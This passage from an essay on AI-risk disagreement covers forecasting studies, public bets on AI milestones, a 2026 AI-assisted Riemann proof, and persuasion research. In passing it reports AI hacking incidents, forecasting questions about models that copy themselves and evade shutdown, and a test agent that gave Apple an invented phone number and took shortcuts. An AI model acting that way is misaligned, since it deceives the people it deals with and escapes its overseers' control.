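The opposite was true of whether safety researchers would halve their estimates. The median skeptic would ignore the result, while concerned participants expected the researchers not to halve them and would become more worried if that proved right. Ten of the 22 said that a year of at least 15 percent growth in the world economy before 2070 would raise their estimate of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as proof that people had managed to control it. An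 advocate should ask a skeptic what they would conclude from an event before arguing over whether it will happen.

These rankings come from two groups of eleven people, and many of the differences between questions could be due to chance. Some answers were also unstable. After ten minutes on the question about two growing AI disasters, concerned participants said a "yes" would put their estimate at 37 percent, but after an hour on essentially the same question, they said 17 percent.

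### Why neither group moved much

By the end, the median estimate had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 percent among skeptics and fallen from 25 to 20 percent among concerned participants. Argument contributed little to even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the attention that governments and the public had begun to give AI after GPT-4 came out. Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered theirs, and a sixth raised theirs only to correct a typing mistake.

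Ignorance of the other side's arguments doesn't explain this. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. In a closing survey, each group could summarise the other's best arguments in terms close to those the other group used. There may still be a deeper kind of understanding that eight weeks can't produce.

The two groups also largely agreed that powerful AI would arrive. The median skeptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would beat humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. Most of these skeptics were therefore not capability skeptics who think AI will stall for good. They doubted that it would quickly dominate the physical world or want to kill everyone. The median skeptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future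 in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

The groups' forecasts over a thousand years were similar. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group a 40 percent chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make most people's lives miserable in that time. The concerned group put most of that risk before 2100. A question that will be answered by 2030 can't do much to settle when in the next thousand years such a disaster would happen.

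A disagreement about how to reason underlay the disagreement about dates. Skeptics tended to argue that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and that long chains of events rarely happen as predicted, while concerned participants tended to argue that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Both arguments involve multiplying probabilities, but the first treats survival as the default and the second treats extinction as the default. Skeptics also gave little weight to theoretical arguments not yet confirmed by observation, which the concerned group relied on more. More evidence about AI would reduce these differences only slowly, because the two groups would interpret it differently.

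Arithmetic also helps explain why the skeptics' estimates changed so little. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of ever raising that estimate to 1 percent. A skeptic whose estimate barely changes may be stubborn, or may just not have seen anything surprising.

Other adversarial collaborations suggest that an advocate and a skeptic should aim to learn when each side is right, rather than to convert each other. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34 percent said their beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said they had not, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Several in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. An advocate and a skeptic might similarly agree, for example, that AI is unreliable in office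 work and dangerous in computer hacking.

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried another way of finding good questions. In *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), experts connect forecasting questions in a branching diagram, where the answer to one determines which comes next. This addresses a weakness of the first study, in which participants were never asked how they would react if several surprising things happened together.

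### Where the cruxes stand in December 2026

AI has settled the mathematics question more than three years early. The question required an AI system to supply the key pieces of a solution to either the Collatz conjecture or an unsolved problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list or the Millennium Prize list. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, and Navier–Stokes is a Millennium problem.

By the participants' own account, the Riemann proof should barely change their estimates of catastrophe. At least half of the skeptics who answered said it wouldn't change theirs at all, and the median concerned participant expected to be slightly less worried. The skeptics had also thought the proof more likely than the concerned group did. A skeptic who said in 2023 that the proof wouldn't change their estimate, and is unmoved by it today, isn't changing their standard. But a capability skeptic who used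 to say that AI would never do original mathematics was wrong about that, and should be asked what follows from it.

The METR question is harder to judge. METR's November measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete don't answer it, since a model could do a week's programming without being able to pay for its own computers or evade people trying to turn it off. The question, which has four years left to run, also requires an evaluator to find all three abilities, either in the real world or in a close imitation of it.

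Another question was whether a developer would try to disable or destroy one of its own expensive systems after the system sought power. Skeptics had given this a 5 percent chance and the concerned group 30 percent. Autonomous hacking counts as seeking power, so the AI hacking incidents of summer 2026 are relevant. They don't settle the question alone, because the developer must also have tried to disable the system, and ending a test is arguably not the same thing. Gebru and Bender's view that poor security caused the incidents shows a further difficulty. When people say in advance how they would react to an AI that hacks, worried people imagine something sinister and skeptics imagine a technicality, so they can give different answers even if they would agree about any actual case.

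### Asking people to consider the opposite

Once people know a result, they tend to judge it by whether they like it. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one finding that it deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. Both sides found the study they agreed with more convincing, and their views ended up further apart.

In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested two ways to reduce this bias. Telling some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible did little. It helped much more to tell others to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the same study the same way if its results had supported the other side. In a second experiment, people chose questions to test whether a stranger had a certain personality. Prompting them to think about the opposite personality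 again did more to correct one-sided questions than telling them to be fair.

An advocate and a skeptic arguing about AI should discuss both outcomes of a test before anyone knows the result. The advocate might say that the test was too hard if the model fails, and the skeptic might say that the answers were in its training data if it passes. Either complaint may be right, but if they raise it beforehand, when neither has a result to defend, they can use it to improve the test. Afterward, each can ask whether they would have accepted the same method had the result favoured the other side.

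Considering the opposite view helps people read evidence fairly, but Koriat and colleagues' results suggest that it may not improve their estimates much. The forecasters in the 2023 study were paid to spend eight weeks considering the opposite view, with moderators, and their estimates still differed by a factor of more than 100.

### Is the question a trap?

A skeptic has good reason to be wary when an advocate asks what would change their mind. If the skeptic names an easy test, AI may pass it next year, and the advocate will say the skeptic must now believe in catastrophe. Naming a hard test makes the skeptic look closed-minded. The advocate takes no similar risk, especially if their own prediction has no date.

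The objection is correct if only one person answers. It is much weaker if the advocate answers first and both say how much the evidence would change their estimates. A skeptic who has written "this would take me from 0.1 to 1 percent" can point to that if someone later claims they promised to go to 50 percent.

When advocates say what would change their own minds, they need to name at least one result that they think could well happen and that would noticeably lower their estimate of the risk. In the 2023 study, concerned participants said that a convincing theoretical solution to the problem of aligning AI would cut their estimate from 25 to 2 percent, but they gave it only a 5 percent chance of appearing by 2030, so that answer isn't enough on its own. Their answer to the METR question was also weak by this standard. They thought it 75 percent likely that nobody would find the three abilities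 by 2030, but this would lower the median participant's estimate only from 25 to 22.8 percent. They could reasonably reply that 2030 leaves 70 years for things to go wrong, but a skeptic could just as reasonably ask what evidence they should have seen by 2040.

A more dangerous problem is that a skeptic may name evidence that would arrive too late to be a warning. The event that would have worried the study's skeptics most was a pair of AI disasters, the second of which had to kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $10 billion of damage. If someone would support precautions only after such disasters, it is fair to ask what they would expect to see a year or two earlier.

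People also can't always predict what will change their minds. Concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies would make little difference to their estimates, but several later lowered their estimates because politicians had started to pay attention. Since people who say what would change their minds are predicting their own reactions, both people should be allowed to revise their answers until the result comes in.

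A fair exchange might end with each side writing down what would change its mind. The skeptic commits to raising their estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent and supporting compulsory independent tests if METR or a similar group finds by the end of 2028 that a model can copy itself, cover its own costs and avoid shutdown. The advocate commits to lowering their estimate from 20 to 11 percent and no longer asking for anything stricter than those tests if competent evaluators have looked hard by then and found no such model.

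## What happened when predictions about AI were written down in advance?

Several skeptics and advocates have written down their predictions about AI, and some have bet money on them. Skeptics have mostly been wrong about mathematics and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems), while optimists have mostly been wrong about dates. People's responses to a wrong prediction are at least as informative as the tally of who was right, because a fair correction can look much like changing the criteria to avoid admitting a mistake.

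### Two skeptics who conceded early

In 2022 a forum writer urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, to sound the alarm because powerful AI might be close. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, two researchers who thought this overstated, offered to bet that at most one of seven events would happen by January 1, 2026. A prediction market about the bet, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, lists some of the events, including a score above 80 percent on every subject in MMLU, a broad exam for AI models; a score above 90 percent, without a calculator, on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems; and a single training run on hardware that would cost $1 billion to rent. It also lists a robot that could handle the dishes nearly as fast as a person and a self-driving Tesla that made fewer than one major mistake per 100,000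 miles.

One reader bet $500 against Barnett and Besiroglu's $500. Another took a version that ran until 2030, in which the pair risked $500 to win $1,500. At those odds, the bet is worth making for anyone who thinks their chance of winning is above 25 percent, and Barnett said he expected to lose it. The terms of a bet therefore may not reliably show what the bettor believes.

A few months later Google's Minerva model scored above 50 percent on MATH, where the previous best had been 6.9 percent. Barnett had relied on other people's descriptions and examples of the problems, but now he downloaded them and read them himself. Many were simple, and a version of GPT-2, a small and outdated model, had set the old record. He cut his estimate of his chance of winning to 50 percent for 2026 and 25 percent for 2030. He conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, at least two years before the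 first deadline. Barnett later called it a really bad bet even for someone who expected AI to develop slowly. He was surprised that more people hadn't accepted it, since anyone who knew the benchmarks could have seen that the predictions were poor.

Barnett also said that the MATH result had brought forward his forecast for human-level AI by only a few years, because the test was easier than he had thought. Anyone could check this reason by reading the problems, and he lowered his odds in public and later conceded, so it seems less like an excuse than it would on its own.

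Someone who bets that the world will end has little use for winnings paid afterward. So when the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of extinction, Caplan paid first. If no such disaster has happened by the start of 2030, Yudkowsky pays Caplan his winnings.

### Eight tasks out of ten by the end of 2027

Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published the terms of a more ambitious bet on December 30, 2024. Gary Marcus is the cognitive scientist and AI critic mentioned earlier, and Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They chose ten tasks, in rising order of difficulty:

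- Four are things an ordinary adult might manage: following a new film, including its jokes and plot twists; answering searching questions about a new novel; writing short biographies and obituaries without inventions; and learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours.
- Two need an expert: writing persuasive legal briefs that cite no imaginary cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
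- Four are at the limit of human ability: Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, and translating arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks. Both also promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the result decides only who chooses the charities. One system doesn't have to do all the tasks, but ten separate specialised systems would not count. A panel of judges that both men accept will decide. The panel can credit AI with a task nobody has tried if it looks feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that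 the result would not depend on progress in robotics.

Brundage's side makes sense only for someone at least 91 percent sure of winning. Marcus's side would be a good bet even for someone who thought AI had an 80 percent chance, and according to an update to the post, readers should not infer his beliefs from the odds. The threshold also helps Marcus, because AI can fail only two of the ten tasks. Three of them require prize-level books, screenplays and discoveries "with little or no human involvement", so Brundage loses if AI fails those three, even if it does the other seven perfectly.

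The bet is still open, and the judges may take months after the deadline to decide it. In early 2025, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. They had little doubt that AI would manage some of the individual tasks, and gave it a 99 percent chance of answering questions about novels by 2030. AI's mathematical results since then have made the proof-translation task look much closer, but AI is still weak at new games. The judges may also have to decide whether solving a problem like Navier–Stokes counts as a "Nobel-caliber" discovery, and their answer could settle the bet.

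Marcus and Brundage made the proof-translation task easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. The judges can now count it as done if a program succeeds on 20 out of 20 papers from different fields. In March 2025, after mocking predictions that AI would soon do everyone's job better than they could, Litt bet that AI would not be able to write a mathematics paper worthy of a top journal. He had conceded by August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. Besiroglu took the other side of the bet, this time predicting fast progress.

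### Forecasts that were too low, and forecasts that were too early

Superforecasters have underestimated AI at mathematics too. As mentioned earlier, those in a 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold standard in July 2025 with 35 points out of 42. The skeptics in the later adversarial collaboration came from the same tournament.

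Someone whose 2.3 percent forecasts are accurate should see such an event happen about once in 43 times, so one miss doesn't prove that the method was bad. But this single result favors a rival who had said 23 percent by a factor of ten. A second miss makes bad luck a weaker explanation. Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that in 2026, superforecasters gave a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year. The Riemann hypothesis was solved in November. However, people quote these two forecasts because the outcomes were surprising, so they are not a fair sample of superforecasters' forecasts about AI.

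The optimists' record on dated public claims is no better. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve of the most prominent predictions about AI. By August it had graded five and counted only one, the Olympiad gold medal, as a hit. The four misses were Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Dario Amodei's that it would write 90 percent of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Prominent predictions are likely to be extreme, which may partly explain this score.

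Amodei's forecast was much less wrong than Hinton's. By September 2026, AI was writing nearly all the code at many software companies. The direction was right, but a date is part of a prediction, and an optimist who quietly changes the year is doing much the same thing as a skeptic who swaps one test for a harder one. Vague wording makes this easy. *2025 in AI predictions* records a guess by the researcher known as Davidad that by December 2026 "the RSI loop on algorithms will probably be closed" (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). No company reports that AI improves itself without people, but AI now does so much of the work that Davidad could claim to have been nearly right. The prediction's wording is too vague to settle whether that claim would be correct.

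Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show how to do better. In January Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted the longest time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours on software tasks. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which pointed to just under 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours because progress seemed to have sped up, and put her 20th and 80th percentiles at about 15 and 40 hours. She also listed five things that AI couldn't yet do, such as playing Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old, and gave each an 80 percent chance of being possible by December. She said she therefore expected to get about four right. Stating the expected number of errors in advance lets other people check whether the things she gives an 80 percent chance happen about 80 percent of the time.

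By March, Cotra (2026) thought the software forecast was much too conservative, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. A new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, though the uncertainty range was 5.3 to 66 hours. A simpler count persuaded her. Of the 19 tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time. She now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

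The revised forecast should also be checked against results. In METR's November tests, the best models reached about a working week, which is at or below the top of Cotra's January range and far short of 100 hours. Going from five hours to 100 within a year would have required a doubling about every 12 weeks, and METR found one about every 16. The comparison is rough because the November tests used new and more open-ended tasks, but the forecast Cotra withdrew may turn out to be better than its replacement. People who have just been surprised can overcorrect, so a good record should keep both forecasts.

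It also helps to write an easy and a hard version of each milestone, as *Hurtling through 2026* does. In one pair, the easy version was roughly that AI could make a decent game from a one-paragraph prompt. The hard version was that it could make a text adventure with ten hours of play as good as one of the classics of the genre. A later check found that the first had probably been met, ahead of schedule, and that the second clearly had not. A single milestone would have given only a yes or no, and the two camps could have gone on disagreeing about how far AI had got.

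### CRUX: researchers predict their own results

CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) runs its own tests, whereas bets usually rely on tests run by someone else. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues introduced it in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* as a group of 17 researchers from universities, government, charities and industry with differing expectations about AI. The group gives a small number of messy real-world jobs to AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, and then reads the logs of their actions.

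In CRUX's first test, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It wrote a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted everything in 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later. The agent's two notable errors were losing track of login details the team had given it, which forced someone to step in, and giving Apple an invented phone number. The whole test cost about $1,000, nearly all of it spent on checking whether Apple had replied. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple a month before publishing, because spammers could soon do the same thing thousands of times.

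The second study concerned AI research, and this time the team collected predictions first. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and extra money for experiments. Researchers who had written the papers then graded the results as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Before seeing any results, twelve collaborators answered a survey about what the agents would do, though one skipped some questions.

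| Question to the collaborators | Their prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Will the paper earn at least a "weak accept"? | Median chance of 30% | The graders rejected both papers |
| Will the agents find anything of interest to the original researchers? | Median chance of 60% | Yes, a few minor findings |
| Will the agents get stuck in errors they can't fix? | 9 of 11 expected it | No, apart from one software bug that the team fixed |
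| Will they take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid? | 10 of 12 expected it | Yes |
| Will they cherry-pick their results? | 7 of 11 expected it | The team found no significant sign of it |
| Will the paper have obvious formatting errors? | 7 of 11 expected it | Yes, both papers broke the nine-page limit |

On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper scored 2 and the other 1. The agents began with sensible ideas, close to those the human researchers had started with, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. They asked AI reviewers for criticism and got plenty, but responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing their approach. Both agents stopped with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

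The headline result should change few people's views. If each paper had a 30 percent chance of success and the two were independent, both would fail about half the time. The engineering result was more surprising, and it went against the pessimists. Most of the collaborators had underestimated the agents' engineering, which someone who read only the word "rejected" would miss.

Before the results were known, two-thirds of the survey's respondents also said that limits in the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, might explain a failed run. A supporter of AI could easily have offered the same explanation afterwards as an excuse. Because the worry was already on record, the team repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw most of the same failures. The worry remains, since the repeat covered only one paper and the team could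 not test Anthropic's strongest model.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledged other weaknesses. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the core team, including Kapoor and Narayanan, are known to doubt that self-improving AI will soon escape human control, and the team made many choices in designing and interpreting the study. The collaborators still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or just committed early to a conclusion. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan said they would like opponents of their view to join the core team for future tests. That would help more than adding caveats, particularly if the opponents helped pick the papers.

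Narayanan had also said that a general assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would change his view. The App Store agent came close to doing its job alone, but people spent about eight hours setting it up, so it didn't meet his condition. Agents have improved since, and with a few weeks of 2026 left, it would be reasonable to ask him whether any now do.

Narayanan's answer may matter less now. When the research study came out, he and Kapoor wrote that AI might speed up narrow, checkable work, such as making models more efficient, but that they did not expect this to lead to explosive progress. Their reason would still hold if agents improved. If some part of research can't be automated, even a hundredfold speed-up of everything else achieves little overall, because the slowest part sets the pace. By September, Narayanan was basing his case on human bottlenecks instead of the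 agents' faults, and a working assistant would do little to refute that argument. He changed his argument in public and before AI had clearly passed the test, which is much fairer than changing it afterwards, but he should now name a new test about the bottlenecks.

### The Riemann hypothesis and the people who had not named it

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, tested many people's expectations at once. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had developed with Claude. Its 17 million lines were written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day.

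Almost nobody had expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 2026. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said that neither people nor AI had made progress on it. The leading mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a solution around 2035, and as late as July they had expected one in the 2040s. Claude itself, asked about a 40-day window, put the chance at 0.05 percent. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was more open to the possibility than most. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalled that someone at dinner the night before had asked whether such a proof was still several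 years away, and that he had answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

His title was a joke about a 2021 phrase that describes language models as stringing words together without understanding them. Many readers missed the irony and scolded him for insulting the models. The phrase never came with a test that a proof could pass or fail, so the people who use it have no prediction to take back, but they also earned no credit for predicting anything.

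Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" and then gave reasons not to read too much into it. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and Marcus thought current AI could not have done it alone. The proof relied on Lean and on a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, built over years by many people, and nothing like that exists for medicine or business. He compared the result to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which amazed people but did not carry over to much else.

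The accusation that Marcus moved the goalposts is mostly wrong. The Riemann hypothesis is not among the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage. The closest task, on scientific discovery, required "little or no human involvement" from the start, so he did not invent that condition to explain away the proof. He also says he predicted in 2024 that methods that depend on checkable answers would help mathematics more than other fields, and most of the evidence since then supports that prediction.

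Some of Marcus's other points are weaker. He wrote that, as far as he had heard, the proof introduced no new techniques. But in the letter that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge describes new ideas and says that Claude proposed a central step and "far outpaced me near the finish line". The comparison with Deep Blue is also strained, because Deep Blue only played chess, while models like Claude also write software and legal memos. Marcus could make his position easier to test by saying which result would have impressed him. His remark that Alpöge "didn't just type in a prompt" suggests that a proof of comparable importance from a single request, with no expert steering, would qualify.

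In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) complained about moved goalposts. The complaint is often read alongside Marcus's post, but it was aimed at a fellow researcher, not Marcus. Less than a week after the news, this researcher told Häggström that AI is incapable of real creativity because no AI has ever come up with a question as important as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström joked that once AI has surrounded the Sun with machinery, the same colleague will call it simple engineering and ask why AI hasn't colonised the galaxy.

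He doesn't say what test, if any, the colleague had accepted before, so nobody can show that the colleague changed the standard. His better objection is that the new standard is almost impossible to meet. A question becomes as famous as Riemann's only after mathematicians have struggled with it for years, and AI has been able to do independent research-level mathematics for less than a year. Häggström had reason to be pleased. When someone asked him at a seminar in September 2025 whether a human or an AI would solve the hypothesis, he said he would bet on AI, though he gave no date beyond "the near term".

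In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further than Marcus, arguing that a proof should be something people can share and understand, and that the AI results don't qualify. This view of what mathematicians value has a long history, and people raised similar doubts when a computer helped to prove the four-colour theorem in 1976. But whether people can understand a proof is a different question from what AI can do. A reader may agree that 17 million lines of code give little insight and still conclude that AI has become far better at finding proofs. The mathematician Kit Yates drew that conclusion in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), and expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in perhaps their hardest mental activity.

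### When is a reinterpretation fair?

Some tests turn out to be bad, so people are sometimes right to lower their opinion of a test after AI passes it. The cases above suggest some ways to tell whether someone is correcting a mistaken view of the test or evading its result.

Dated statements are the most useful evidence. Marcus can cite the terms of a bet, and Barnett could cite a list of events. Without such a record, as with Häggström's colleague, both the accusation and the defence rely on memory.

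It also matters whether the objection rests on something learned about the test. Barnett discovered that the MATH problems were easier than people had told him, which would have been true even if AI had failed them. The objection that "real creativity means asking great questions" doesn't rest on any discovery about the Riemann hypothesis and could have been made at any time, so it is suspicious that it came up that week.

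Even someone who reinterprets a test fairly has to give something up. Barnett had a good reason to think less of the MATH test, but he still lowered his odds and later conceded the bet. Someone who says that a passed test never mattered should accept that they can no longer use it to show that AI is weak, and should name another test that AI could pass within a few years.

The same standards apply to people who worry about AI. After the proof, Yudkowsky wrote that the Riemann hypothesis was the one mathematical result that people had named in advance, for three decades, as the obvious sign of dangerously advanced AI. He compared the news to a company announcing that it had enriched a million tons of uranium to 15 percent, which is below weapons grade, by a process that might go further. Kai Williams found a well-known mention of the hypothesis in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*,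 where an AI asked to prove it turns the solar system into computing hardware. That passage illustrates what an AI might do with a badly chosen goal and doesn't describe a proof as a warning sign.

The written record from 2023 is some evidence against Yudkowsky's claim. In the adversarial collaboration, the median concerned participant said that an AI solution to a problem of this kind would leave them slightly less worried. The concerned group had only eleven people, and others may have seen the hypothesis as a warning sign all along. But people who say after a result that it had long been a warning sign need to prove it, just as they would if they said it had long been irrelevant.

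Some people also overreacted. Within a week of the proof, bettors raised their odds from 5 percent to more than 50 percent that someone would settle another famous problem, P versus NP, before 2028. Mowshowitz thought 5 percent had been too low but that the jump was excessive.

### Did anyone become more worried?

People in these cases changed their minds about capability far more readily than about danger. Barnett and Besiroglu bet against fast progress, then learned that AI was improving faster than they had thought, and responded by co-founding Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work. Litt's concession was also about capability, specifically who can write mathematics papers.

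The bet between Marcus and Brundage can't settle how risky AI is either, because they disagree about risk less sharply than the stakes suggest. According to their post, Brundage expects very rapid progress and wants "brakes", while Marcus worries about rapid progress unless research on aligning AI with human values keeps up. If Brundage wins, neither will have to change his position on safety.

Forecasts of benchmark scores are also only loosely connected to larger beliefs about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to expect faster gains on a hard mathematics benchmark. But it notes that two people can predict the same scores and still disagree by years about human-level AI if one of them thinks the scores mean less. That person would not take a correct score forecast as confirming anything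 about human-level AI, let alone catastrophe.

Those who did treat the Riemann proof as news about danger, such as Yudkowsky, were already worried. He argued that the methods behind it should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. Kai Williams described both that possibility and its opposite, a world in which AI solves the hardest problems in mathematics but can't plan a wedding. The disagreement is about whether skill at checkable problems carries over to AI research and then to the outside world, and the proof is weak evidence on that. CRUX's research study tests the carryover to AI research more directly, and its team plans to repeat the test with stronger models. An advocate and a skeptic who want their next prediction to bear on risk could write down now what each would conclude if one of those papers were accepted.

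## Does admitting weaknesses make a message more persuasive?

Admitting to a capability skeptic that "AI still fails at a lot of office work" might make them more willing to listen, but it can backfire if that is all they remember. Psychologists have compared messages with and without admissions of weakness since the Second World War, mostly on topics far from AI, such as homeopathy and unemployment figures. Applying their results to AI risk therefore takes some guesswork.

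### Answering an objection matters more than mentioning it

In early 1945, the US Army feared that its soldiers would expect Japan to give up soon after Germany did. Army psychologists Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield played groups of soldiers one of two talks arguing that the war in the Pacific would be long. One gave only reasons to expect a long war, while the other also mentioned reasons to expect a short one. They reported in 1949 that the one-sided talk worked better on men who already expected a long war, and that the two-sided talk worked better on men who had expected a short one.

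That is encouraging for anyone addressing skeptics, but the two-sided talk in the experiment left out an obvious opposing argument, that the Soviet Union might join the war against Japan, and some listeners held the omission against it. An advocate who promises to take objections to AI risk seriously and then skips the skeptic's main one could get the same reaction.

A two-sided message can either answer the opposing arguments, which makes it refutational, or only mention them. The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe compared both kinds with one-sided messages in a 1999 meta-analysis, which he summarised in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002). Across 42 studies, messages that answered the opposing arguments were slightly more persuasive than one-sided messages, with an average correlation of 0.08. Across 65 studies, messages that only mentioned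 the opposing arguments were slightly less persuasive than one-sided messages, with a correlation of −0.05.

Both effects are small. If half of all the people in an experiment are persuaded, a correlation of 0.08 means that about 54 percent of those who read the two-sided message are persuaded, against 46 percent of those who read the one-sided message. When the two-sided message mentions an objection without answering it, that eight-point advantage becomes a five-point disadvantage.

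Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990) also found this order in *Testing a model of message sidedness*, which compared all three types directly, using 17 messages. Answering the objection worked best, ignoring it came second and merely mentioning it came last. Mike Allen's 1991 meta-analysis found the same order.

O'Keefe's explanation is that an advocate who raises an opposing argument without answering it gives the audience a reason to disagree. This may do less harm with capability skeptics, because they already know that AI makes mistakes. But they may not have heard an answer to that objection.

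These averages are a poor guide to any single message, though. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reanalysed the same 107 comparisons, which involved about 20,000 people. The average effect was almost exactly zero when both kinds of two-sided message were combined. The prediction interval, the range in which the result of the next similar study will probably fall, ran from −0.28 to 0.27. A new two-sided message could therefore do noticeably better or worse than a one-sided one.

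Some of that spread must come from mixing answered objections with unanswered ones. But narrowing the conditions rarely made results predictable. O'Keefe and Hoeken looked at 93 average effects for particular kinds of message or audience, across 15 choices a writer might face. For 90 of the 93 effects, the prediction interval still included both positive and negative values.

Adding evidence was a much safer choice. Messages with more evidence were more persuasive than messages with less, with an average correlation of 0.23 and a prediction interval from 0.04 to 0.40, entirely above zero. Only one other choice of the 30 reviewed was as consistent. An advocate with room for one more sentence should probably use it for evidence, and should concede a limit mainly because the limit is real.

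### Readers who have already made up their minds

Two-sided messages may also make people with strong attitudes more open to the other side. *Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for a Variety of Deeply Entrenched Attitudes* (Xu and Petty, 2022) reports this effect across three studies with 963 people. Xu and Petty's earlier work, which Young describes in *People on opposite sides*, had found that the advantage of a two-sided message was greater the more people's attitudes were based on morality. That could apply to skeptics who object to the power of AI companies, since their objection is largely moral.

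However, people who say they are open to a view may still reject it. *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026) measured belief itself, in three experiments with 1,124 people who thought homeopathy worked. Most of them read two texts, one describing individual studies that favoured homeopathy and the other explaining that the evidence as a whole shows it works no better than a placebo.

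In the third experiment, some participants read only the text about the evidence as a whole, and more of them changed their minds than in any other group. Three of the four two-sided versions did significantly worse. The fourth described the favourable studies first, then asked participants how trustworthy they found research on homeopathy, and then gave the overall conclusion. The researchers suspect that people who had just praised the research found it awkward to dismiss. Without a rating in between, the order of the texts made no detectable difference.

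An advocate could fairly borrow this sequence if both findings came from one source. For example, Epoch AI found that none of six models met its standard for an employee, and also that AI progress had sped up on three measures. The advocate could show the skeptic the first result, ask whether they trust Epoch's testing, and then show them the second. The skeptic could still reasonably answer that the two findings rest on different tests. The homeopathy experiments also had the advantage that they could end with a scientific consensus, which an advocate for AI safety lacks.

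### A range costs less trust than "nobody knows"

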